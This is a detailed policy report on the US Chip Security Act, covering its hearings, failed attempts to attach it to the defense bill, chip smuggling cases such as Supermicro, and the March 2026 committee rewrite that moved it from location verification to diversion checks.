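If a committee does not act on a bill, the Senate can take the bill away from it by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. Adding the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) was a more realistic route. By July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren were leading several senators who wanted it in the NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Banks's office.

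That route avoids a committee vote, but it gives the chairman more influence. In a markup, Scott would have had one vote out of 24, and a majority could have approved the bill over his objection. In the defense bill talks, he could probably have blocked it alone, no matter how many committee members had cosponsored it.

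## Hearings, investigations and smuggling cases before the committee vote

Congress does not appear to have held a hearing on the Chip Security Act before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it in March 2026. Members raised the bill at hearings on other subjects and in statements after smuggling arrests. They heard a great deal about smuggling but much less about whether location verification would stop it.

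### The DeepSeek investigation

The House Select Committee on China's first case about smuggled chips concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had alarmed American investors in early 2025. On April 16, three weeks before Cotton introduced the bill, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi released a report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", in which they accused the company of passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party, stealing from American AI labs and using Nvidia chips that the United States restricts (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). According to the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), DeepSeek got the chips through shell companies and outside vendors.

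DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about having to train models on Nvidia's H800, according to *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Nvidia could legally sell that chip to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's use of Nvidia hardware does not prove smuggling by itself. The smuggling charge depends on the evidence about intermediaries.

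The two lawmakers also asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and about the chips' actual users. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) quotes Nvidia's reply that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that its Singapore business involved shipments to places like Taiwan and the United States, not China. The reply covered where Nvidia ships its products, but smugglers usually move them after Nvidia has shipped them.

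In *Moolenaar* (2025), the House Select Committee on China later described the bill as "a direct response to bipartisan concerns" the committee had raised. The bill addresses purchases through shell companies, because a chip that had been moved to China would no longer respond from its declared location. It would not address most of the committee's other complaints. For example, in a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2026) objected that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer when giving it technical support. A location check could not have shown Nvidia whether DeepSeek had military ties.

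### What the hearings covered

| Date | Committee | Witnesses | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | House Foreign Affairs, South and Central Asia Subcommittee | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | BIS budget |
| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on China | Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall, Jack Clark | AI competition with China |
| November 20, 2025 | House Foreign Affairs, South and Central Asia Subcommittee | Dean Ball and others | Chipmaking tools |
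| December 2, 2025 | Senate Foreign Relations, East Asia subcommittee | Chris Miller, Tarun Chhabra, Gregory Allen | China's challenge to American AI leadership |
| January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs, full committee | National security experts | Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
| February 24, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs, South and Central Asia Subcommittee | David Peters, head of enforcement at BIS | Export control enforcement |

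Huizenga opened the June 12 hearing by discussing smuggling and the budget but did not mention his own bill. Kessler requested $303 million for BIS, including $6 million for engineers and technical experts, Axios reported. BIS would need such people to judge whether a chip security mechanism worked. Zafar reported in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Kessler also discussed how to keep chips sold to Gulf countries from reaching China.

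The House Select Committee on China discussed the bill directly at its June 25 hearing. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Moolenaar told Beall, of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, that the bill would require "chip tracking after sale". He then asked how important it was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips illegally. Beall called it one of the most critical national security issues of the time and said that measures like the bill were "absolutely instrumental" if the government wanted to sell American AI abroad. He also said that more than 100,000 chips had reached China, without saying that this figure was an estimate.

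Moolenaar had asked Beall about the importance of the goal, but not how the tracking would work or how a smuggler might defeat it. Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025) reported that Beall wanted the bill passed. But when Representative Ashley Hinson asked him about espionage, he named as urgent two other matters that location checks would not stop: Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through cloud services, and the open release of powerful AI models.

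The other two witnesses supported export controls more generally. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design the controls and monitor compliance. Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, warned that controls alone would not be enough because China would get better at making its own technology.

Witnesses at the November hearing criticized weak enforcement and staff shortages at BIS, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). They were discussing chipmaking machines, which the bill does not cover. In January, the full committee discussed whether the government should allow H200 sales to China at all. Location verification has little bearing on that question, since a chip licensed for export to China is supposed to be there.

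At the Senate hearing in December, Miller (2025) challenged the bill's premise in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He wanted the government to do more to stop smuggling but saw no evidence of smuggling "at a scale that impacts the strategic balance". He said large Chinese technology companies were training models in data centers abroad because they could not get enough chips at home. This shows that smuggling does not meet Chinese demand, but the amount smuggled could still be large.

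Speaking for Anthropic in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the administration not to allow legal exports of chips like the H200. Neither Miller nor Allen discussed location verification in his written statement. The Foreign Relations Committee has no jurisdiction over S. 1705, although the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Ricketts, is a cosponsor.

Huizenga made his strongest case for the bill on February 24, 2026, the day after Reuters reported that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. He said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) that with the bill in place, "DeepSeek can never again use the black market" to get the chips it needs. That claim was too strong, and less than a month later he and Cotton wrote to Lutnick that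 "no tool is foolproof".

When members asked Peters whether chip smuggling was happening, he replied, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling," according to Lokmat Times. His written testimony, Peters (2026), does not mention location verification. He instead asked for more resources and higher fines, neither of which was in the bill as introduced.

Peters's argument about fines is weaker for AI servers than for cheaper goods. The maximum fine under export control law is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. He compared this with roughly $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. But twice the value exceeds $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000, and many of the chip deals that worried Congress were hundreds of times that size.

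### The administration's position

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that officials "explore" using new and existing location verification features to make sure that advanced AI chips are not in "countries of concern", according to Transformer. Huizenga said that his bill directly supported the plan's recommendations. The bill would go further than the plan by giving Commerce 180 days to make location verification mandatory.

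Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, confirmed that the government was exploring the idea, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The group also quotes Kessler as calling AI chip smuggling to China "just a fact". The White House, however, had downplayed smuggling, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026).

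Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In July 2025, two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer reports that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The request was reasonable, since the hearings had done little to examine the technology, but a review with no deadline would also have suited companies that wanted no requirement at all.

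By March 2026 the sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, were tired of waiting for Commerce. In their March 20 letter to Lutnick (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), they asked the department to start requiring "technical anti-diversion solutions" before the bill passed. They evidently believed Commerce already had the power to do this. A law would still set a deadline and prevent a later administration from simply dropping the requirement.

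### The cases that sponsors cited

The letter cites smuggling cases as evidence for the bill. The cases range from criminal prosecutions to press reports about companies that have not been charged. Location checks would have worked much better in some cases than in others.

Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 sites in early 2025 and charged three people with falsifying paperwork to hide that Nvidia chips declared for Malaysia were going to China. The bill is well suited to detecting this kind of diversion, but only if Commerce's rules require a location check on arrival. If the chips went straight to China, the lack of a response from Malaysia would have alerted the exporter.

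The letter also cites Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. US officials were investigating the company but had not charged it. Even if Megaspeed is innocent, location checks might have quickly shown whether the chips that Nvidia could not at first find were still in the declared data centers, though they would not have shown whether Chinese customers were renting them.

In "Operation Gatekeeper", US authorities broke up a ring that bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy for a hidden customer, and removed the manufacturer's labels. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in the scheme, which involved at least $160 million of chips.

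The bill would do less to stop this scheme, because its requirement applies to exports. A smuggler who buys chips inside the United States and ships them out under a false description will not add a location mechanism first. The checks would help only if Nvidia installed the same software on chips for the domestic market. Nvidia might well do so to avoid maintaining two versions, but the bill does not require it.

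The Justice Department announced charges in another case on November 20, 2025, the day of the hearing on chipmaking tools. According to the sponsors' letter, four men built a network that sent Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Moolenaar said that day that the case showed why the bill was "urgently needed", though none of the defendants had yet been convicted. He described them as three Chinese nationals, but the department's announcement also referred to US citizens. Checks from nearby landmark servers could have shown that the chips had left Southeast Asia if the exporters had installed the mechanism and someone outside the network saw the results.

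An unnamed US official made the claim about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips and said they were probably in a data center in one of China's autonomous regions. If so, the chips had already evaded export controls, and a smuggler could keep them offline. A large group of chips suddenly going offline might have alerted investigators earlier, but it would not have shown where the chips had gone or stopped DeepSeek from using them.

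In February, Huizenga also cited a case that location verification would not have addressed. He said Huawei had obtained enough components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million AI chips, and that BIS learned of it only because a technology blog noticed. Huawei designs those chips itself and would have had no reason to build in a location check for the US government.

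### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case became public on March 19, 2026, a week before the committee vote, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two associates, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. They charged the three with conspiring to violate export control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to Converge Digest. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, while Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which told Reuters that it had cooperated with them. Liaw left the company's board. No court had tested the allegations when the committee voted.

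eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed a front company in Southeast Asia to order servers, which Supermicro often assembled in the United States and shipped through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly kept thousands of dummy servers to show to inspectors. Cotton and Huizenga wrote that the smugglers used hair dryers to remove labels from the real machines and put them on the dummies.

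Reuters described the case as the smuggling of at least $2.5 billion of technology. According to eWeek, that figure covers everything the front company bought in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million of US-assembled servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Allen put the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000. If chips accounted for the servers' entire cost, $510 million would have bought roughly 8,500 to 20,000 chips, and $2.5 billion roughly 42,000 to 100,000. The largest AI data center cluster in March 2025 had just over 200,000 chips. If prosecutors prove that most of the servers reached China, Miller's view that smuggling was too small to matter strategically will be much harder to defend.

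A ping-based check would have been a good defense against the alleged deception. A dummy server with a genuine label may fool a visitor, but it lacks the chip's secret key, so it cannot respond in the chip's place. The real servers would have replied too slowly from China or not at all, and thousands of unresponsive machines belonging to one customer would have been hard to explain as routine downtime.

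On-site audits, which later drafts of the bill accept as a security mechanism, would have been much weaker because the alleged scheme included staged inspections. It also matters who receives the results. The duty to report would have fallen on the license holder, which might have been Supermicro, and prosecutors say one of the company's founders was directing the fraud. Its compliance staff, whom the defendants allegedly also deceived, could have raised the alarm only if they saw the data themselves.

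The bill could not have stopped the shipments alleged in the indictment even if Congress had passed it immediately. Cotton introduced it on May 8, 2025, while the alleged deliveries were under way, and its requirement would have taken effect up to six months later.

Even so, the case gave the bill "new urgency", according to Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, told Axios, "No American AI chips to China." That policy is stricter than the bill, which would not block licensed sales. The Justice Department announced a separate smuggling case on March 25, and Mast's committee took up the bill the next day.

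## The first attempt to attach the bill to a defense bill, in 2025

Huizenga tried to add the bill to the fiscal 2026 NDAA almost seven months before the Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it. The House Rules Committee has two drafts on file, and their file names suggest that both were uploaded in the last days of August 2025.

The older document is a draft substitute dated July 15 that shows edits to the bill as introduced. It may have been meant for a committee markup that summer. The newer one, a "discussion draft" of Huizenga's amendment dated August 29, would have added the Chip Security Act to Rules Committee Print 119–8, the version of the defense bill that was going to the House floor.

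### A slower and narrower requirement

The two drafts are close in substance, and both are easier on exporters than the introduced bill. The main changes in the August draft were these:

| Provision | Introduced bill, May 2025 | Draft amendment, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Reporting duty for license holders | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
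| Study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Chips not marketed for AI data centers | Covered | Commerce need not cover them |
| Companies that only manufacture chips | No exception | Commerce need not cover them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement, on conditions |

The technology still had to be feasible on the date of enactment, so the extra six months would have been for writing the rule and installing software, not developing a new technique. The fiscal 2026 defense bill became law on December 18, 2025. Had it included the August draft, Commerce would have had until December 18, 2026, to impose the requirement, rather than mid-June under the original deadline.

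Commerce would still have had two years after the study to require any further mechanisms, so the last of them could have arrived four years after enactment instead of three. But the deadline for reporting the study's results to Congress stayed at one year, so the report would have been due a year before the study.

The reporting duty hardly changed apart from its deadline. The drafts left its key terms undefined and still did not require Nvidia to share what it knew with a server maker that held the license.

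### More ways to comply

The introduced bill required exporters to have chips "outfitted with" location verification. The drafts required a mechanism to secure the chips and gave four examples of what would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for
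- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify a chip's location "with significant confidence"

The certification option would have mattered most to large American cloud companies, which run data centers around the world. They could have vouched for their own chips instead of having each chip answer pings, as long as Commerce found that they kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the hardware. This would have worked fairly well for chips that were switched off or had no outside connection, and a company that runs its own data center is unlikely to smuggle chips. The option would not have helped the front company in the Supermicro case, which prosecutors say was in Southeast Asia.

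Audits are a weaker substitute, because a smuggler can stage an inspection. The drafts did not specify how often "periodic" audits must take place, or whether Commerce or the exporter would choose among the four options. If exporters could choose, those with the most to hide would have had good reason to avoid pings.

### Exemptions and a way out

Both drafts added a rule of construction that included the language on kill switches and specified that the measure did not require Commerce to mandate location features built into the hardware. This addressed the complaint that companies would have to redesign their chips.

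The clause would also have spared companies that fabricate chips without designing them, such as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and left the work with Nvidia. The last item covered products "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", such as powerful gaming cards that can exceed the export control thresholds. A separate provision let Commerce narrow the definition of a covered product for the same purpose.

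These were weaker than true exemptions. Under the clause, the measure did not require Commerce to cover such companies and products, but Commerce might still have chosen to. The test for data center chips also depends on marketing, which the seller controls.

The waiver could have weakened the measure much more. Each year, Commerce would have compared foreign AI chips with American ones. It could then have issued a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If the rule failed to deal with foreign chips that were undermining the measure's goals, the Secretary could have waived any of the measure's requirements.

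The waiver provision responded to a reasonable worry that customers who disliked location checks might buy chips from a foreign company that did not use them. The United States would then lose both the sale and the ability to track the chip. But to issue a waiver, the Secretary needed only to give two congressional committees seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Congress would have had no vote, and the draft set no limit on how long a waiver could last, so an administration that disliked the requirement could have used a waiver to end it.

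The study of further mechanisms also became narrower. The introduced bill aimed to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, whereas the drafts aimed to detect diversion. Consistent with this change, the July draft removed workload verification from the list of methods to study, though Commerce could still have examined any other method it considered appropriate. The drafts added public consultation and would have required Commerce to develop incentives, such as faster licensing, for chips with better protection. Commerce would still have had to require any enhancement that its study identified.

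Many of these changes match what the industry wanted. Its trade groups had objected to the tracking requirements in July, and the drafts gave companies more time, more options and fewer products to cover. No public record shows who asked for the changes, so the link to the industry is an inference. The sponsors kept the central requirement and added a statement that diversion to China was "a significant and growing issue". Huizenga's amendment to the next year's defense bill would instead begin with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

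The August draft was also unfinished. One passage allowed Commerce to demand information from license holders so that it could keep a record of exported chips. A drafter had left a bracketed question there: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The draft also had two question marks in place of a deadline for the first assessment of foreign chips. Huizenga may have filed it as a placeholder while he settled the details, which members can do when a filing deadline is close.

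### The Rules Committee's decision

The House Rules Committee did not allow the amendment, so the House never voted on it. The committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), published on September 9, lists the 298 amendments that members could offer on the floor, and the chip measure is not among them. Huizenga led two of the listed amendments, one on military spending by NATO members and the other on Chinese efforts to build or buy foreign ports.

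The report does not show whether Huizenga withdrew the amendment or the committee refused it. Most amendments that year were withdrawn or refused. The report mentions an amendment numbered 1,145, which suggests that the committee allowed at most about a quarter of those filed.

Other export control proposals seem to have fared no better. House members had proposed dozens of amendments on export controls, sanctions and foreign investment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendment Would Scrutinize Dual-Use Exports to China* (2025). Judging by the committee's summaries, none of the 298 amendments it allowed would have changed Commerce's licensing rules for exports. It did allow an amendment from Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, LaHood and Gottheimer, all original sponsors of the Chip Security Act, on preparing the Pentagon for advanced AI.

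One possible reason is jurisdiction, since export controls belong to Foreign Affairs, not Armed Services. But the Rules Committee let the House vote on an amendment to repeal the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war in Iraq, which also belong to Foreign Affairs. Jim McGovern, a Democrat, had moved to allow that amendment, and three Republicans joined the committee's four Democrats to pass the motion.

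Democrats forced 14 such votes on amendments at the meeting. That was their only win, and none of the other 13 motions concerned chips. The bill had ten Democratic cosponsors in the House by then, but nobody on the Rules Committee put the chip amendment to a recorded vote. Huizenga may have already withdrawn it, or it may have been refused and the bill's supporters decided not to fight the refusal.

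The House passed its defense bill 231 to 196 the next day, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA passes House with five nuclear amendments, Senate still loitering*.

### The Senate chose a different chip measure

There is no sign that Cotton or another senator offered the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) as an amendment to S. 2296, the Senate's defense bill. A filing could have been overlooked, because senators file hundreds of amendments that never get a vote. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page, *S. 2296 (119th) Congressional Activities*, lists 250 amendments for this bill. S. 1705 had only three cosponsors at the end of August, so it would have been a weak candidate.

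The Senate's defense bill did include the GAIN AI Act, a measure by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". On September 4, Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding it to the bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The act would also have required exporters to fill all outstanding American orders first and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

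Banks supported both GAIN and the Chip Security Act. He became a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act on September 11, a week after Wicker's proposal, according to congressional records. GAIN would have limited legal sales to China, while the Chip Security Act was meant to catch illegal ones.

On October 9, the Senate agreed to the substitute text for its defense bill, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296*, and passed the bill 77 to 20. GAIN was in the manager's package, a group of amendments that the bill's managers considered uncontroversial. The bill also included another economic measure aimed at China, a version of the Biosecure Act, which would restrict federal purchases from certain biotechnology companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill with Biotechnology, Export Control, Foreign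 Investment*.

### How the GAIN AI Act failed

GAIN was already controversial when the Senate passed it. In September, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), an alert from the law firm Akin. The administration worried that GAIN would undermine a strategy of selling American technology around the world and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China.

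Nvidia argued that the rule would make American companies less competitive and that there was no evidence that American customers had to wait for its best chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. The House's defense bill had no similar provision, as an October article on Mondaq, a legal news site, noted. GAIN's supporters therefore had to win over the House negotiators and keep the Senate's support.

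In November, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject the measure, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left it out of the defense bill. Its supporters then sought stricter limits on chip sales through another bill, the SAFE Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

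Headlines credited Nvidia's lobbying with getting GAIN dropped, but this was the reporters' interpretation. The White House also opposed GAIN, and Republicans, who controlled both chambers, might have dropped it for that reason alone. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump and members of Congress on the day the news broke, which was probably too late to decide the matter, though Nvidia had been lobbying for months.

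### Why the final law left out the Chip Security Act

The House passed the final defense bill on December 10 (Yang, *US–China Competition Underscores House-Approved NDAA*, 2025), and the Senate passed it on December 17 (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). It became Public Law 119-60 the next day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3838 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

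The defense act became law without the Chip Security Act's requirements. In their March 2026 letter to Lutnick, which Capitol Releases reproduces, Cotton and Huizenga were still working "to get the Chip Security Act passed into law", which would have been unnecessary if the defense act had already imposed those requirements.

The attempt probably failed because neither chamber had backed the bill before the final negotiations. The House did not vote on Huizenga's amendment, and the Senate apparently had no counterpart to consider. Supporters could still have tried to persuade the negotiators to add the bill, but the negotiators were already under pressure to remove a different chip measure that the Senate had passed.

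The Rules Committee published its list almost three months before GAIN's defeat, so the defeat cannot explain why the House left the Chip Security Act out of its own defense bill. The defeat is also weak evidence of how the White House would have treated the Chip Security Act. The administration objected to GAIN because it would restrict sales the government wanted to allow. Location verification would not have blocked those sales, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring it.

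Nvidia and the trade groups had more reason to fight both measures, and they may have pressed the Rules Committee or the negotiators to keep the Chip Security Act out, but nobody has documented that they did. Press coverage of chip lobbying that autumn mainly concerned GAIN, so its account of Nvidia's victory is not evidence about the Chip Security Act.

The bill also had weaknesses unrelated to lobbying. Its text was still changing, and Huizenga would have had to fill gaps in the August draft before Congress could enact it. No committee had approved any version. The negotiators were willing to take a measure from outside the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction, since the final law included the Outbound Investment National Security Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology. But for the Chip Security Act they would normally have sought the consent of two chairmen,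 Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Tim Scott of Banking, and neither had yet put the bill to a vote.

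## The March 2026 committee vote and the rewritten bill

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the Chip Security Act to a vote on March 26, 2026, ten months after Huizenga introduced it. The committee replaced the bill's whole text and approved the new version 42 to 0. The rewritten bill gave companies more time and more ways to comply and left more decisions to the Commerce Department, but its requirement to report missing chips was stricter in one respect than the original's.

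### The markup

Supporters had expected the vote since early March. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), dated March 3, urged members to vote yes when the committee next met. It cited a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also argued that BIS could not keep up without technical help.

FDD Action's March 25 alert repeated the bill summary from an earlier alert. That summary already listed several features that the introduced text lacked, including protection for the way chips function, so the outline of the rewrite existed before prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment on March 19. The case gave members a reason to act, but it probably had little effect on the text.

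The chip bill was one of 20 measures on the agenda, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Markup of Various Measures* (2026). The others covered subjects such as religious freedom, Venezuela and foreign aid, and the committee approved all of them.

Sources differ on how members voted. Bloomberg reported that afternoon that the committee had approved the bill by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records names. But CongressDocket's *Various Measures* (2026), a copy of the markup record, lists a 42–0 vote by "yeas and nays", in which the clerk records each member's position. Huizenga's office gave the same figure in a statement that Capitol Releases' *UNANIMOUS* reproduces.

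Both accounts can be accurate. Committee chairs often take a voice vote first. If a member then asks for a recorded vote, the chair can postpone it and hold several together later in the day. A reporter who heard only the voice vote would have described it correctly. It is a guess that this happened here, but the recorded vote counts as the committee's decision.

Nine of the committee's 51 members did not vote on the bill. The turnout of 42 was the lowest for any of the 14 recorded votes that CongressDocket lists for the day, and 46 members voted on seven of the other bills. Some members may have left the room, and others may have preferred not to take a position. Half of the 14 votes were unanimous, so unanimity on this bill was less unusual than it sounds. But the committee split 26 to 20 over abolishing a foreign aid agency, so its members were willing to oppose bills they disliked.

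The substitute is the only amendment to H.R. 3447 in the markup record. The record gives only the final result for each bill, so members may have offered others that failed or were withdrawn.

Huizenga said that the bill benefited from "the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In Congress, "technical assistance" usually means that officials have commented on a draft's wording, often without endorsing it. Huizenga did not say in that remark which changes came from industry, but he confirmed that companies had a part in the rewrite.

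As of December 6, 2026, the House did not appear to have held a standalone vote on H.R. 3447, although Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* had reported that the bill "now heads to the full House". After a committee orders a bill reported, the chairman must file a written report before the bill goes on the House calendar. The committee did not appear to have filed one by that date, and the last action that U.S. Congress lists for the bill is the March 26 order to report it.

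House leaders could have used suspension of the rules to bring the bill up without a report, and it would have been a natural candidate because nobody had opposed it in committee. It is unclear why they did not. In June, Huizenga returned to the defense bill.

### From location to diversion

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post critical of the bill, quotes the substitute's main clauses on mechanisms, deadlines and reporting. FDD Action's summary and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate describe most of the other changes.

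| Provision | Introduced bill, May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exporters must have | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Accepted methods | Those that verify location | Audits, attestations, pings or other methods |
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | 1 year |
| Departments that Commerce must consult on it | None | State, Defense and Energy |
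| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a new location, a new user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
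| Chips for uses other than AI | Covered | Not covered by the requirement |
| Effect on how chips function | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | A rule of construction protects functionality |
| Enforcement | No provision | BIS can enforce the security requirements |
| Who must supply information for Commerce's records | License holders | Unlicensed companies in the supply chain too |
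| Keeping those records | Optional | Optional |

The longer deadlines and the list of accepted methods came from Huizenga's drafts of summer 2025, which are on file with the House Rules Committee. The committee went further than the drafts by rewriting the reporting duty and making the additional mechanisms optional.

The substitute changed the main requirement from a location check to "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". An inspector who counts servers in Johor can supply some evidence of that without location software.

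Some supporters continued to describe the bill as if it still contained the earlier requirement. Moolenaar said after the vote that the bill would advance the president's AI plan "by implementing location verification", and FDD Action told members that chips would need location verification mechanisms before export. Under the substitute, Commerce could require these mechanisms, but it could also accept audits alone.

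In Rehman's reading, Commerce would make that choice, not the exporter. The safest rule would match the method to the risk. For example, Commerce could accept an attestation from an American cloud company that runs its own data centers but require pings from a new Malaysian reseller.

The substitute also kept the condition that techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and added that verification must be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable". Depending on how strong a rule it wants, an agency could read the added phrase as an instruction to do as much as it can or use it to excuse a weak rule.

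The change from "shall" to "may" matters most for the later stage, because the Secretary could now agree that a further mechanism was appropriate and still do nothing.

The two-year limit stayed in the sentence, which now gives Commerce a permission rather than a duty. The limit may therefore mean that the permission expires, whereas before it would have required Commerce to act by a deadline. A company could argue that Commerce lost this power after two years, though Commerce would still have its general authority over exports.

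### The duty to report silent chips

The introduced bill did not make clear whether license holders had to report a chip that stopped responding. Under the substitute, Commerce must issue a final rule on reporting within a year. The rule must require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, but it must allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first.

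The clause does not name the company responsible, so Commerce could place the duty on whichever firm sees the results, including Nvidia if it ran the checks but held no license.

The time allowed for repairs would largely determine how useful the reports were. If an operator had 100,000 chips and 1 percent missed a weekly check for ordinary reasons such as maintenance, then without a grace period BIS would receive reports on 1,000 chips a week from that operator alone, and a real theft would be hard to spot among them. A grace period of several months would remove most of the false alarms, but it would give smugglers time to ship the chips, install them and close the shell company.

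The duty's effectiveness would also depend on the mechanism Commerce required. With daily pings, a chip that left Malaysia would fail its check within a day, but with one audit a year, a smuggler could move the chip the day after an audit and no check would detect it for another 12 months.

The substitute's reporting duty is narrower in one way. The introduced text would have required a license holder to report a sale if it learned that chips approved for one Malaysian company had been sold to another. The substitute's reporting clause covers tampering and diversion to destinations of concern, so such a sale would not trigger a report by itself. Smugglers often start with this kind of transfer, from an approved buyer to a shell company in the same country. BIS could still punish an unauthorized transfer under existing law, but it might learn of the transfer later.

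Huizenga's office said the measures would detect smuggling to unauthorized "countries and end-users", but the reporting clause focuses on countries.

### Scope, penalties and records

Under the rewritten bill's rule of construction, the required mechanisms would not affect how a chip works or cover chips exported for uses other than AI, according to FDD Action. The bill would also require Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones.

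The rule of construction addresses part of an earlier objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* had warned that a kill switch in chips used for health care, safety products or critical infrastructure could put lives at risk if the surrounding systems could not shut down safely. The rewritten bill would not require a kill switch, and it would not cover many of the chips in such equipment.

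The exception for other uses needs a clear test, because many processors can both train AI models and run weather simulations. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the defense bill shows one way to draw the line. It excludes central processing units, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centers. A smuggler could not evade that test by claiming to do weather research, because it depends on how the manufacturer designs and sells the product.

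FDD Action also lists authority for BIS to enforce the new security requirements. The June amendment would treat a violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute, which would make violators subject to that law's fines and criminal penalties. Without such a link, an exporter that ignored the requirement could have disputed BIS's power to punish it.

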